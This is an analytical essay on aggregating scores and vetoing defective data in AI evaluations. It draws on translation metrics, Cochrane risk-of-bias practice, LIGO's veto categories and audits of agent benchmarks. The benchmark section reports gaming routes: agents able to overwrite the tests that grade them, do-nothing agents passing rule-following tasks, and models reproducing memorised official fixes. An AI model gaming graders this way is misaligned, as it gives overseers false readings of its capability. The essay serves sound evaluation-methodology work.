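The problem was also hard to see in the average scores. When Zainaldin and colleagues left out the three hardest recipe passages, the recipes' mean score was 93.1, two points below the theoretical work's 95.2. But with the veto rule, 61.9% of those recipe translations passed, compared with 86.7% for the theoretical work. The researchers recommend the rule for readers who cannot check the Greek, but think the score alone may be better for experts who can spot and correct an isolated error. A regulator who receives test results without the transcripts likewise cannot check them for individual errors.

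Sample length complicates the use of a single score even when there are no critical errors. Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025), in *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation*, quote a large institutional client who would fail a one-page translation for a single major error and a seven-page one for three or four. A linear rule would tolerate seven times as many errors in seven pages as in one. The researchers asked quality managers at three large organisations how many errors they would accept in samples of various lengths, and found that tolerance rose roughly with the logarithm of length. A logarithmic curve through that client's two examples reaches only five or six errors at 20 pages. This is evidence of what managers accept, which may differ from how much harm the errors do.

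Evaluators also disagree about the severity levels. *LQM* (2026), a study of machine translation, keeps the 1, 5 and 25 multipliers. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), on the translation of internet memes, drops the critical level because it found no meaningful distinction between critical and major errors in fluent machine translations. The largest penalty for a single error is then 5 points.

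### Penalising the worst defect separately

GREP, a system for scoring rooms that AI models have designed and furnished, includes a penalty that does not shrink as the room gets bigger. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *GREP*, score each room on eight measures, such as whether objects collide and whether people could use the furniture. The formula for each measure is:

score = 100 × (1 − 0.4P) × (1 − B/N)⁴

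Every confirmed defect has a penalty between 0.4 and 1. P, the largest penalty for any one defect, measures how bad the worst defect is. B/N measures how widespread defects are, where B is the total penalty across all objects (with a maximum of 1 per object) and N is the number of objects in the room.

| Room | Score for usability |
|---|---|
| 20 objects, one chair that is awkward to use (penalty 0.4) | 77.5 |
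| 20 objects, two such chairs | 71.3 |
| 20 objects, one chair that nobody can use (penalty 1) | 48.9 |
| 200 objects, one chair that nobody can use | 58.8 |

The first awkward chair lowers the score by more than 22 points and the second by only about 6, because the second does not make the worst defect worse. A room with an unusable chair can never score above 60 for usability, however many good objects it contains. In MQM, by contrast, an error lowers the score by only a tenth as much when the sample is ten times longer.

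But good scores can again make up for bad ones in the next step, when Cao and colleagues take a weighted average of the eight measures. Usability counts for 32% of the total, collisions for 15% and style for 3%. If everything else is perfect, the 20-object room with the unusable chair gets 83.6 overall, and a room of the same size with the most severe kind of collision gets 92.3. Anyone who wanted to rule out severe collisions would have to check for them directly.

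### Twenty-five scales for the same trials

Medical researchers have tested whether the choice of scoring scale affects conclusions. In 1999 Jüni and colleagues used 25 existing quality scales to score 17 clinical trials that compared two forms of heparin, a drug used to prevent blood clots after surgery. For each scale, they compared the results of the high-quality and low-quality trials.

On six scales, the trials rated high-quality showed no significant advantage for the newer form of heparin, while those rated low-quality showed that it worked better. Seven other scales reversed the pattern. The two groups gave similar results on the remaining 12. Depending on the scale, the high-quality trials implied anything from a 37% lower risk of clots with the newer drug to a 10% reduction that could easily have been due to chance. A reviewer who trusted only high-quality trials could have reached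 either conclusion through the choice of scale.

Some of this disagreement was probably random, since dividing 17 trials into two groups leaves few in each. But the researchers also found no significant relationship between the trials' overall scores and the size of the drug's apparent effect. They then examined three features of the trials individually, and one seemed to matter. When the people who assessed patients for clots knew which drug each patient had received, the trials exaggerated the newer drug's benefit by 35% on average. The confidence interval ran from 1% to 57%, so the study is stronger evidence against relying on overall scores than for the importance of that feature.

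Assendelft, Koes and colleagues (2000), in *Scoring the quality of clinical trials*, objected that the comparison was unfair. They had designed one of the 25 scales and had since revised it, but Jüni and colleagues had used the 1991 version. This is a reasonable defence of their scale, but a reviewer would still have to choose among scales without knowing which one was right.

### Why medical reviewers moved to separate judgments

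Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, now tells its reviewers not to use summary scores. Higgins, Altman and Sterne (2017), in *Assessing risk of bias in included studies*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, give several reasons:

- Nobody can easily justify the weights.
- Many scales award points for things that have little to do with whether the result is biased, such as ethical approval or a calculation of the sample size.
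- Scales often reward researchers for reporting how they assigned patients to treatments, whether or not they did it properly.

The chapter also distinguishes quality from risk of bias. Surgeons know which operation they are performing, and that knowledge can bias even a trial conducted to the highest possible standard. Calling such a trial "low quality" would be unfair to the researchers, but a high quality score would mislead anyone who relied on the result. The same is true of a high score for the Zero Energy runs.

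The move away from scores was well under way before 2017. *Recommendations by Cochrane Review Groups for assessment of the risk of bias* (2008) examined the instructions of 50 Cochrane groups and found that 41 recommended judging separate components and nine recommended a scale. All 41 told reviewers to check whether researchers could have known in advance which treatment the next patient would get, but only two of the nine groups that recommended scales did.

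*Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) describes Cochrane's current method. Reviewers judge one result of a trial at a time, since the same trial can measure deaths reliably and pain badly. They answer factual questions in five areas: how the researchers assigned patients to treatments, whether patients got their assigned treatment, whether data are missing, how the researchers measured the outcome, and whether the researchers chose which results to report after seeing them. Reviewers rate each area "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk" and give written reasons.

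The overall judgment is the worst of the five, which is the minimum from the compensation example. Reviewers can also raise it to "high risk" if several areas have "some concerns" that together make the result doubtful. GREP's formula similarly counts both the worst defect and the accumulation of smaller ones, but Cochrane's reviewers can override the proposed judgment if they explain why.

An evaluator of AI agents could judge the tasks, the environment, the grading and the choice of which attempts to count separately. The batch with 0.20 accuracy would be rated "high risk" for grading, and its near-perfect completeness would not change that. These judgments are still partly subjective. Higgins, Altman and Sterne acknowledge that reviewers can do little to validate any such tool, because they never know how biased a trial really was. But when the judgments are separate, a reader who disagrees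 can see which one to dispute.

### Where a single number helps

Three categories are too coarse for some purposes. If 200 datasets all raise "some concerns", the categories do not show which to repair first, but a score can rank them. A score can also help developers who want to keep the best part of a huge pool of training text.

Scores tend to be more reliable for ranking than for pass/fail decisions. Cao and colleagues had one AI model score 12 rooms five times each under identical conditions. One room's score ranged from 74.9 to 91.1, so with a threshold of 85, whether it passed would have depended on the run. A second model scored six of the rooms 4.8 points higher on average but ranked them almost identically. The sample is small, but it illustrates how changing the judge can move data across a threshold while barely affecting their order.

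A score can also reveal a trend. The batch that scored 0.785 passes the threshold, but if the previous ten batches scored about 0.98, the fall should prompt someone to investigate. Scores are only comparable if the measures and weights stay the same, because a new formula can change the score even when data quality hasn't changed.

Perhaps the best use of a score is to decide what people should check. BatteryLake uses language models to extract facts about each battery, such as its chemistry, from web pages and papers. Each extracted fact has a confidence score. Facts below a threshold go to an expert, and the remaining errors are:

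errors left in the data = share accepted automatically × error rate among those accepted

Suppose the software accepts 80% of the facts and 2% of those are wrong. If experts check the other 20% and make no mistakes, 1.6% of all the facts will still be wrong. A stricter threshold might accept only half the facts, with an error rate of 0.5%. That would leave 0.25% of all the facts wrong, but experts would have to check two and a half times as many facts. BatteryLake sets stricter thresholds for the facts that matter most, such as a battery's chemistry and its rated capacity. Someone would also need to check a random sample of the accepted facts to estimate their error rate.

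### Keeping the details beside the score

BatteryLake stores the outcome of each of its 26 rules with each dataset's overall score. A researcher can use the score to narrow the collection, then look at the outcomes of the rules that matter to their study. Someone who does not need temperatures could accept a dataset that fails only the temperature check, while someone studying the effects of heat could reject it even if its score is high. If the designers later decide that a rule deserves more weight, they can recalculate every score without inspecting the data again, as ATLAS can with its virtual defects.

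The details are also more useful than the score for fixing problems. Cao and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to revise five furnished rooms three times each. When the model received only the score, it changed the layout in 5 of 15 revisions and the average score fell slightly. With a report that listed the defects, it changed the layout every time, and the average rose from 0.585 to 0.676 on a scale of 0 to 1. The test was small, and GREP both produced the reports and scored the results, so some of the gain may come from the model fitting its revisions to GREP's criteria.

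Stored outcomes are only as trustworthy as the checks behind them. BatteryLake's contributors run the validation software on their own computers, and the platform verifies their reports without repeating the checks. *BatteryLake* advertises 41 curated datasets, but its catalogue shows that only 12 had completed every stage, including quality control, when the researchers submitted the paper.

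## When should one defect exclude data, and what does exclusion cost?

A veto rule usually removes some sound data along with the defective data. If it removes too much, or mostly removes sound data of one kind, it can make the result less accurate. LIGO, the US observatory that made the first direct detection of gravitational waves, has measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of its veto rules.

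LIGO has two detectors, in Washington state and Louisiana. Each uses lasers to compare the lengths of two 4-kilometre arms, which change very slightly when a gravitational wave passes. Merging black holes can produce such a wave, but trains, thunder and faulty electronics also disturb the measurement. Many of these disturbances cause glitches, short bursts of noise that can look like signals. Hundreds of other sensors, including seismometers and magnetometers, monitor the equipment and its surroundings. Staff use these sensors to trace glitches to a cause, then exclude data recorded while that cause was present.

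### LIGO's veto categories

LIGO sorts vetoes by how serious the problem is and how well staff understand it. *Methods for Reducing False Alarms in Searches for Compact Binary Coalescences* (Slutsky, Blackburn and colleagues, 2010) describes an early version of the system, from a run that ended in 2007. *LIGO Detector Characterization in the Second and Third Observing Runs* (Davis, Areeda and colleagues, 2021) describes the version LIGO used from 2016 to 2020, which is summarised in the table. Its last column gives possible equivalents for a test of AI agents.

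| Category | Problem | What LIGO does | Possible equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The detector is set up wrongly, or its data are missing or uncalibrated | Removes the data before any analysis | The evaluator ran the wrong version of the model |
| 2 | A well-understood fault, usually lasting seconds | Uses the data to estimate the normal level of noise, but discards candidate events in them | A known tool failure: the transcript counts towards the tool's failure rate but not the model's pass rate |
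| 3 | A statistical link with glitches, without a clear explanation | Discards candidate events in some searches | Attempts on one server fail unusually often, and nobody knows why |

A category 2 veto can be very precise. For example, a control signal causes a glitch when it exceeds the largest value its digital channel can hold, and staff can locate that overflow to within a second. Trains near the Louisiana detector were a category 3 problem in the earlier run. Staff knew when each train passed but not how the slow ground movements turned into sudden high-frequency glitches, so they had to flag whole minutes around each train to catch much shorter glitches.

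The earlier system also had a fourth category for weak links, such as aircraft passing within a few miles. Staff did not exclude these data, but they consulted the flags when examining individual candidates.

### Efficiency and deadtime

Two numbers describe how a veto performs:

efficiency = bad events removed / all bad events

deadtime = data removed / all data

LIGO measures a veto's efficiency on loud triggers, which are moments when the data strongly resemble a signal. Almost all of these come from noise. Deadtime is the share of observing time that the veto removes.

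Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 transcripts, of which 50 are defective. A rule flags 60 transcripts, and 40 of those are defective. Its efficiency is 40/50, or 80%, and its deadtime is 60/1,000, or 6%. The ratio of efficiency to deadtime is 13.3. A rule that picked transcripts at random would have a ratio of about 1.

The ratio also equals the share of flagged transcripts that are defective (67%) divided by the share of all transcripts that are defective (5%). It therefore cannot exceed 20 in this example. A rule that flagged one defective transcript and nothing else would reach 20, but its efficiency would be only 2%, so a high ratio does not prove a rule is useful.

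Slutsky and colleagues report these figures for two of LIGO's vetoes:

| Veto | Efficiency | Deadtime | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow, flagged seconds only | 1.4% | 0.0037% | Over 300 |
| Overflow, plus 1 second before and 4 seconds after | 1.7% | 0.013% | 130 |
| Trains, all triggers | 2% | 0.69% | 3 |
| Trains, very loud triggers only | 20% | 0.69% | 30 |

Adding five seconds around each overflow removed another 0.3% of triggers and about 0.009% of observing time, a ratio of roughly 30. The added seconds were therefore still far noisier than average, even though including them more than halved the veto's overall ratio and made it look worse. An evaluator has a similar choice when a server fails. The rule could exclude only the attempt that was running, or every attempt from that hour, and it makes sense to compare the extra defects caught with the extra transcripts lost.

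The train veto had the same deadtime in both rows, but it caught ten times the share of very loud triggers. A rule that looks mediocre across all defects can still be good at removing the most damaging ones.

LIGO sometimes leaves a known fault in the data because no veto removes enough glitches to justify the lost time. Davis and colleagues give the example of weak glitches from lasers that monitor mirror alignment. From 2016 to 2020, category 1 vetoes removed between 0.08% and 1.93% of each detector's time, depending on the detector and period. Category 2 vetoes in searches for mergers removed less than 0.4%.

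### Veto safety

A rule with high efficiency and low deadtime can still remove good data that contains the signals being sought. LIGO calls a veto unsafe if a real gravitational wave could trigger it. To check, staff imitate waves by feeding artificial signals into the system that controls the detector's arm lengths, then count how many the veto would remove. A veto unrelated to the signals should remove about the same share of them as of observing time, and LIGO does not use a veto that removes a significantly larger share of the signals. In the run that ended in 2007, staff evaluated hundreds of flags and sensor channels and found one unsafe channel.

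In the transcript example, suppose the model succeeds at a dangerous task in 95 of the 950 sound transcripts, a rate of 10%. The rule wrongly removes 20 of them. If these 20 are typical, about two are successes, and the rate among the remaining sound transcripts is 93/930, still 10%. But if all 20 are successes, the rate falls to 75/930, or about 8.1%. The rule's efficiency, deadtime and ratio are the same in both cases.

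A rule might exclude every transcript in which the agent opens a file outside its assigned folder, because such files sometimes contain leaked answers. But an agent that is good at hacking may open those files for legitimate reasons, so the rule could easily remove some of its best work.

The bias matters much more here than the loss of data. With 950 valid transcripts and a true rate of 10%, the standard error (the typical random error in the measured rate) is about one percentage point. Losing 20 typical transcripts barely changes the standard error, but if all 20 are successes, the measured rate falls by almost two points.

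An evaluator could copy LIGO's check by running the rule on 100 transcripts of successes known to be genuine. The rule in the example removes 20 of 95 real successes, so it would probably flag about 21 of the 100, compared with 6% of all transcripts and 2% of sound ones. This difference would show that the rule disproportionately removes real successes. The test transcripts would have to resemble the model's real successes, including the unusual ones. LIGO has the same difficulty with extreme signals. Slutsky and colleagues note that a merger inside the Milky Way could be strong enough to overflow the control system and trigger a veto, though they expect staff would recognise it.

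LIGO's problem is easier in one respect, because a train in Louisiana has no connection with a distant black hole. Excluding the minutes around the train mainly reduces observing time. In an agent test, however, the defect and the result can have the same cause. A long attempt has more chances to crash, and the model may also have been making progress in it. Excluding crashed attempts could then remove many that were likely to succeed.

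### Running a search with and without vetoes

LIGO judges a candidate by its false alarm rate, which is how often noise alone would produce an event at least as strong. To estimate this rate, software shifts one detector's data in time by more than a gravitational wave could take to travel between the two sites. Any event that still appears in both detectors must be a coincidence. Vetoes remove some glitches from the data, so there are fewer strong coincidences and a real signal has a lower false alarm rate.

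*Effects of Data Quality Vetoes on a Search for Compact Binary Coalescences* (Abbott, Abbott and colleagues, 2017) compared searches of 2015–2016 data with and without vetoes. Both searches excluded uncalibrated or missing data and periods with test signals. The paper used simulated signals to measure the volume of space in which each search could find them, multiplied by the observing time. This product accounts for both effects of a veto, which can increase the volume by excluding noise but always reduces the time.

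| Type of signal | Gain, September–October 2015 | Gain, December 2015–January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Merging neutron stars | None | Slight, within the margin of error |
| Heavier mergers, at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100 years | 3–32% | 27–62% |
| Heavier mergers, at a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 years | 34–62% | 45–90% |

The search for neutron star signals gained little because it could already tell them from glitches. A neutron star signal can last a minute, while a typical glitch lasts less than a second and matches only a small part of the signal. Signals from some of the heaviest systems spend less than a tenth of a second in the frequency range LIGO can detect, so a glitch can resemble the whole signal.

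The effect on individual events also varied:

| Event | False alarm rate without vetoes | False alarm rate with vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| First detection, September 2015 | Less than 1 in 200,000 years | Less than 1 in 190,000 years |
| Marginal event, October 2015 | 0.69 a year | 0.33 a year |
| Second detection, December 2015 | 1 in 770 years | Less than 1 in 186,000 years |

The first signal was stronger than any noise event, so vetoes could not raise its rank. Its limit changed slightly because the observing time changed. The marginal event remained too weak to count as a detection, because noise would still produce something similar about every three years. Vetoes made the most difference to the December signal, because they removed one or more noise events that were stronger than it.

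Davis and colleagues later found a smaller benefit when they compared searches with and without category 2 vetoes on eight days of data from April 2019. The vetoes covered thunder and a camera shutter left running on a timer. They removed 0.78% of the Louisiana data and 42% of the triggers above a chosen strength, a ratio of about 54. Yet sensitivity rose by only about 5% for the heaviest mergers, and it fell slightly for lighter ones, roughly in line with the lost time. The researchers think improvements to the search software explain the smaller gain, but the two tests are not directly comparable because the earlier one also switched off most category 1 vetoes.

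The searches have since come to exclude different data. *All-sky search for short gravitational-wave bursts in the first part* (2025) reports that in LIGO's 2023–2024 data, searches for mergers excluded only category 1 periods. Searches for bursts of unknown shape also excluded category 2 periods, because they had no expected pattern to help separate signals from noise. *LIGO Detector Characterization in the Second and Third Parts* (2026) reports the same split in later parts of that run, and says category 1 vetoes removed less than about 0.1% of each detector's data in total.

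Searches for mergers now rely more on estimates of how likely a glitch is at each moment, which software called iDQ learns to make. According to *Open Data from LIGO, Virgo, and KAGRA through the Second Part* (2026), a search can use these estimates as vetoes or to rerank candidates. Ranking a doubtful candidate lower keeps it available in case other evidence supports it. AI evaluators could likewise give doubtful transcripts less weight if they could reliably estimate how likely each one was to be defective.

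### A gate that missed the costliest defect

Efficiency gives every defect equal weight, but one kind may cause most of the harm. Besanson (2026) found this in *SARC-DQ*, which tested a gate that checks data just before an AI agent acts on them. The agent had to order stock, and the best quantity depended on the price. Besanson introduced eight kinds of defect, such as an outdated price, and compared the cost of each order with the cost of the order the same agent placed when it saw the true price.

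An outdated price looks like any other number. The evidence that it is wrong is in metadata the agent did not see, such as the date of the last update. Using a better model did not solve this. In a comparison of four Claude models, defects of this type led to significantly wrong orders 60% of the time with the cheapest model and 62% with the most expensive, which cost about 15 times as much.

The gate uses the metadata to check whether a record is recent, has a known origin and is the current version. It also checks that the record is complete, has the right format and agrees with other sources. Depending on the rule, the gate can block the action, send the record for review, give the agent less autonomy or use a trusted store's value instead of the suspect one, but it never changes the original data.

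The gate caught every instance of five kinds of defect and none of the other three. A checker that saw the data without the metadata caught every instance of two kinds, 72% of a third and none of the rest. In a separate experiment with realistic defect rates, the gate caught 62% of all defects and the checker 31%. But the average remaining loss was $294 with the gate and $311 with the checker, and the confidence intervals overlapped almost completely.

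The gate had no rule for one very expensive defect, an unannounced change of units. Besanson measured the overall benefit as:

recovery = (loss without the gate − loss with the gate) / loss without the gate

The target, set before the experiment, was 0.80, and the result was −0.04. Without the unit changes it would have been 0.62.

The gate missed unit changes, which accounted for 83% of the loss, so it could recover at most 17%. Besanson's figures imply that the result was negative, rather than just small, because losses from unit changes were about 18% higher with the gate than without it. The gate did nothing in those cases, so the increase was probably random variation, but it outweighed everything the gate recovered elsewhere.

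Even the gate's clearest success is uncertain. The average loss from outdated prices fell from $134 to about zero, but the confidence interval for the original loss ran from −$32 to $305, so there may have been little loss to begin with.

Besanson also compared the gate with a policy that intervened equally often but at random, much as LIGO compares a veto's ratio with 1. The gate recovered 27% of the available losses and the random policy recovered 16%, so the gate's rules were better than chance at choosing when to intervene. The experiments provide little evidence about the harm of excluding sound data, because none of the methods blocked any. Besanson therefore could not compare how the methods traded missed defects against false blocks.

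### Setting a threshold from costs

Checks often give a probability that an item is defective, and someone has to decide how high it must be to justify exclusion. Let q be that probability, A the cost of admitting a defective item, and E the cost of excluding a sound one. Then:

expected cost of admitting the item = qA

expected cost of excluding the item = (1 − q)E

Exclusion is cheaper when qA is greater than (1 − q)E, which is the same as:

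q > E / (A + E)

If the two mistakes are equally costly, the threshold is 50%. If admitting a defective item is nine times as costly, it is 10%.

In the transcript example, 40 of the 60 flagged transcripts are defective, so q is 67% for a flagged transcript. Excluding it is better unless wrongly excluding a transcript does more than twice as much harm as wrongly admitting one. Of the 940 unflagged transcripts, 10 are defective, so q is about 1%. Excluding those would make sense only if wrongly admitting one did more than 93 times as much harm as wrongly excluding one.

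These probabilities depend on how common the defect is:

q for a flagged item = ratio of efficiency to deadtime × share of all items that are defective

With a ratio of 13.3, q is 67% if 5% of transcripts are defective. If only 0.5% are defective, q falls to 6.7%, and most of the flagged transcripts are sound. LIGO expected category 2 vetoes in its earlier run to have ratios of about 10 or more for the triggers they targeted, but an evaluator should not adopt that threshold without knowing how common the defect is.

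A gate can also hold an item for review. Suppose that A is 9, E is 1, and a review costs 0.5 and always gives the right answer. The cheapest choices are then:

| Probability that the item is defective | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below 5.6% | Admit |
| 5.6% to 50% | Review |
| Above 50% | Exclude |

If a review cost more than 0.9, it would never be worthwhile at these values of A and E. Real reviewers also make mistakes, which narrows the range in which review is worthwhile.

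The costs also depend on how the grader marked the attempt. In a test of dangerous capability, admitting a false pass contributes to a false alarm, while excluding a real pass contributes to false reassurance. For failures, it is the other way round. If false reassurance is nine times as costly as a false alarm, the thresholds are very different:

| Mark in a dangerous-capability test | Cost of wrongly admitting (A) | Cost of wrongly excluding (E) | Exclude if q is above |
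|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| Fail | 9 | 1 | 10% |

Excluding suspicious data is therefore not always the cautious option. A safety evaluator who weighs errors this way would keep a doubtful pass unless it was almost certainly false, but would readily discard a failure that a broken tool might have caused. In a test of good behaviour, the evaluator would instead readily discard a doubtful pass and keep a doubtful failure unless it was almost certainly false.

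Using different thresholds for passes and failures deliberately biases the measured rate in a way that makes models look more dangerous. That may be reasonable when deciding which models need closer study, but an evaluator who wants an unbiased estimate of the rate should apply the same standard to both.

The hardest part is choosing A and E, because a mistake about one transcript matters little when the result is far from a limit and a lot when it is close. LIGO avoids assigning a value to each mistake because its measure of volume and time expresses the benefit and the loss from a veto in the same unit. A veto that removes 6% of observing time is worthwhile if it increases the searchable volume by more than 6.4%, since 0.94 × 1.064 is about 1.

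### Fixing the rules before seeing the results

Suppose a developer will restrict any model that completes at least 20% of a set of dangerous tasks, and a new model passes 21 of 100 attempts. The result is surprising, so staff read the 21 passes and find two in which the model used a leaked answer. They exclude those and get 19/98, or 19.4%, which is below the limit. If they had read the 79 failures as carefully, they might have found four that a broken tool had caused. Excluding those as well would give 19/94, or 20.2%, and the developer would restrict the model.

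Each exclusion in this example is justified, but the overall result is biased because staff looked for defects only in the results they doubted. This can happen even when everyone involved is honest.

LIGO reduces this risk by choosing its vetoes before anyone examines the candidates, based on the condition of the instruments and regardless of whether the data seem to contain a signal. Davis and colleagues explain that LIGO tunes its vetoes to remove excess noise in general, not just in the periods that cause trouble for a search. This makes unintentional bias less likely but also makes the vetoes less effective.

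Staff still examine individual candidates afterwards. In November 2019, LIGO withdrew a candidate after a sensor on one of the mirror mechanisms recorded a similarly shaped disturbance at the same moment. In the early system, staff could also reconsider a candidate that a veto had removed if they found strong evidence that it was real. Slutsky and colleagues would then compare it with the noise present before the veto, so that the candidate did not benefit from a rule it had failed.

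AI evaluators cannot list every defect in advance, because many become apparent only when someone reads the transcripts. They could develop their exclusion rules on transcripts from a pilot test or an older model, then stop changing the rules and apply them to every attempt by the new model. If they find a new defect later, they should check both passes and failures for it, and report the result with and without the new exclusion. An ATLAS-style virtual defect would make it easy to report both, since the exclusion rule is separate from the record of the defect.

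Besanson's study shows that fixing rules in advance is valuable but hard to do completely. Besanson registered the main predictions before the experiments and reported that three of the four had failed as written, including the one about overall recovery. But in an early pilot, the software had cut off most of the agent's answers, leaving only 5 of 100 pairs of results usable, and the verdict was still favourable. Besanson then added a rule that any run with fewer than 80 usable pairs was invalid.

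Besanson also changed the agent's instructions after a first round of experiments showed no effect, and corrected how the study measured losses. The original agent had largely ignored the price, so a wrong price could not affect its orders, and the old measure counted the agent's ordinary mistakes as damage from bad data. Besanson disclosed the changes and kept the invalid runs, so readers can judge whether the changes favoured the hypothesis.

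## What goes wrong in evaluation data?

Besanson's gate failed because it had no rule for the defect that caused most of the damage. To write better rules, evaluators need to know which defects are common in AI tests and in which direction each one biases the results.

Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in 2025. Most of its items check for task validity (only an agent with the tested ability can solve the task) or outcome validity (a pass means real success). The rest cover how openly a benchmark's developers report its limits.

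Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed grading, and all ten had shortcomings in their reporting. The researchers also measured how much some of the flaws could change scores. The table includes CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark that they revised separately.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | 38 points too high |
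| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents could overwrite the tests that graded them | Up to 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests varied the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on web applications) | The grader looked for a command in a log without checking that it had run | 32.5 points too high |
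| WebArena (tasks on websites) | Lenient text matching and an unchecked model grader | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Websites changed after release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

On τ-bench, an agent that did nothing scored higher than one running GPT-4o, which got 35%. The do-nothing agent passed every task where the user asked for something forbidden, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, because the correct response leaves the database unchanged. These tasks test whether an agent follows rules, so the false passes could make a useless agent appear to follow them.

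Only the OSWorld flaw made agents look weaker than they were. This may be because it is easier to prove that a test is too lenient than that it is too strict. As Aggarwal and Hu point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), one wrong solution that passes is enough to show that a test is too lenient. When a solution fails, someone has to study it to find out whether it is wrong or the test rejected a correct solution.

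### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, is the best-documented case of tests that reject correct work. Its creators built each task from a bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model the report and the code from before the fix, and the model has to write its own fix without seeing the tests that grade it. Most of these tests come from the change that originally resolved the report, so they were written to confirm that particular fix.

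SWE-bench Verified is the set of 500 tasks that OpenAI kept after its 2024 screening, in which three reviewers checked each task. Developers went on to report scores on it in most major model releases. OpenAI also tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the tasks caused the slowdown. The company selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

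The engineers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or 82 tasks:

- **Narrow tests (35.5%)** required a specific implementation. One task asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentioned, so a working solution with a different function name failed.
- **Wide tests (18.8%)** checked for work that the task did not request. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the original fix had dealt with three, and the tests checked all three.
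- **Other problems (5.1%)** did not fit either group.

All of these tasks had passed the strict 2024 screening. This may be partly because a reviewer has to imagine a correct solution that a test would reject to notice that the test is too strict. Capable models produce such solutions when they attempt the task.

### Why 59.4% is not the benchmark's error rate

The 138 audited tasks were chosen because o3 often failed them. A strong model is much more likely to fail a task whose tests reject correct solutions, so this selection favored flawed tasks. The audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) have material flaws, but it gives no estimate for the other 362. Since o3 consistently solved those, their tests can be passed, but they could still be too lenient, or so strict that they accept only the solution o3 used.

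Aggarwal and Hu had two language models check all 500 tasks for tests that required something the task description did not specify. They counted a task only if both models flagged it, which gave 117 tasks, or 23%. In a trial on clear-cut cases, the two models together had caught 89% of overly strict tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of sound ones.

Their results also show that the selection effect is strong. The models flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best published submissions had solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those submissions had solved. An auditor would therefore greatly overestimate the problem by checking only the hardest tasks, and almost miss it by checking only the easiest.

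To see how much strict tests affect scores, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests on the flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 failed solutions. With the looser tests, 61% passed. Counting these as successes would raise the score of each of the 30 submissions by 7 to 12 percentage points. This is an upper limit, because a looser test can also let a wrong solution through. When they had the model loosen tests that seemed sound, 29% of failed solutions passed.

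Other tests are too weak. Aggarwal and Hu cite a separate project, SWE-ABS, whose stronger tests rejected about 20% of the solutions that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions. At that rate, a submission that scored 75% would lose 15 points. A total score could therefore be roughly right by chance, if false failures on some tasks offset false passes on others. Rankings would still be less accurate, since the stronger tests changed the rank of all 30 submissions and the looser ones changed the rank of 28.

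If a developer uses coding scores to judge whether a model could do dangerous work unaided, overly strict tests cause false reassurance and weak tests cause false alarms.

### Contamination

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks in training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django, the software involved, had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1 or 4.2.

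To look for more examples, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It gave GPT-5 each task's description and official fix, and 15 turns to draw out details. A second model rated how much each reply revealed. OpenAI also checked for cases in which GPT-5 had given the answer away.

All three models reproduced official fixes or exact details of the descriptions for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash recalled one fix when given only the task's ID. This is convincing evidence that the models had seen parts of the benchmark. But OpenAI reported examples rather than a rate, so evaluators cannot use the results to correct a score.

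Contamination made the strict tests more misleading. If a model could pass the 82 flawed tasks only if it had seen the original fixes, a model that hadn't seen them could score at most 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% that models had already reached. Further progress would then depend increasingly on memorisation. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, urged other developers to do the same, and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro instead.

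Contamination usually causes false alarms in dangerous-capability tests and false reassurance in tests of good behaviour. But it can also cause a developer to miss a dangerous capability when comparing a new model with an older one already judged safe. Suppose both score 60%, but the older model had memorised a third of its correct answers and the new one had memorised none. The new model is considerably more capable despite the equal scores.

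### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, which are longer and have more detailed requirements than those in SWE-bench Verified. The best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, then dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

In July 2026 OpenAI published its own audit of the benchmark. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. The company estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation after less than five months.

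Unlike the 59.4% figure for SWE-bench Verified, this estimate applies to the whole public benchmark, because the filter covered all 731 tasks. It would miss any flawed task that the filter did not flag. The humans and agents disagreed most about tests that were too weak, which the humans named as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, went further and produced a revised benchmark. They repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642. The three audits give very different totals, mainly because they counted different things:

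| Audit | Tasks affected, out of 731 | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, AI agents | 200 (27%) | Tasks judged broken |
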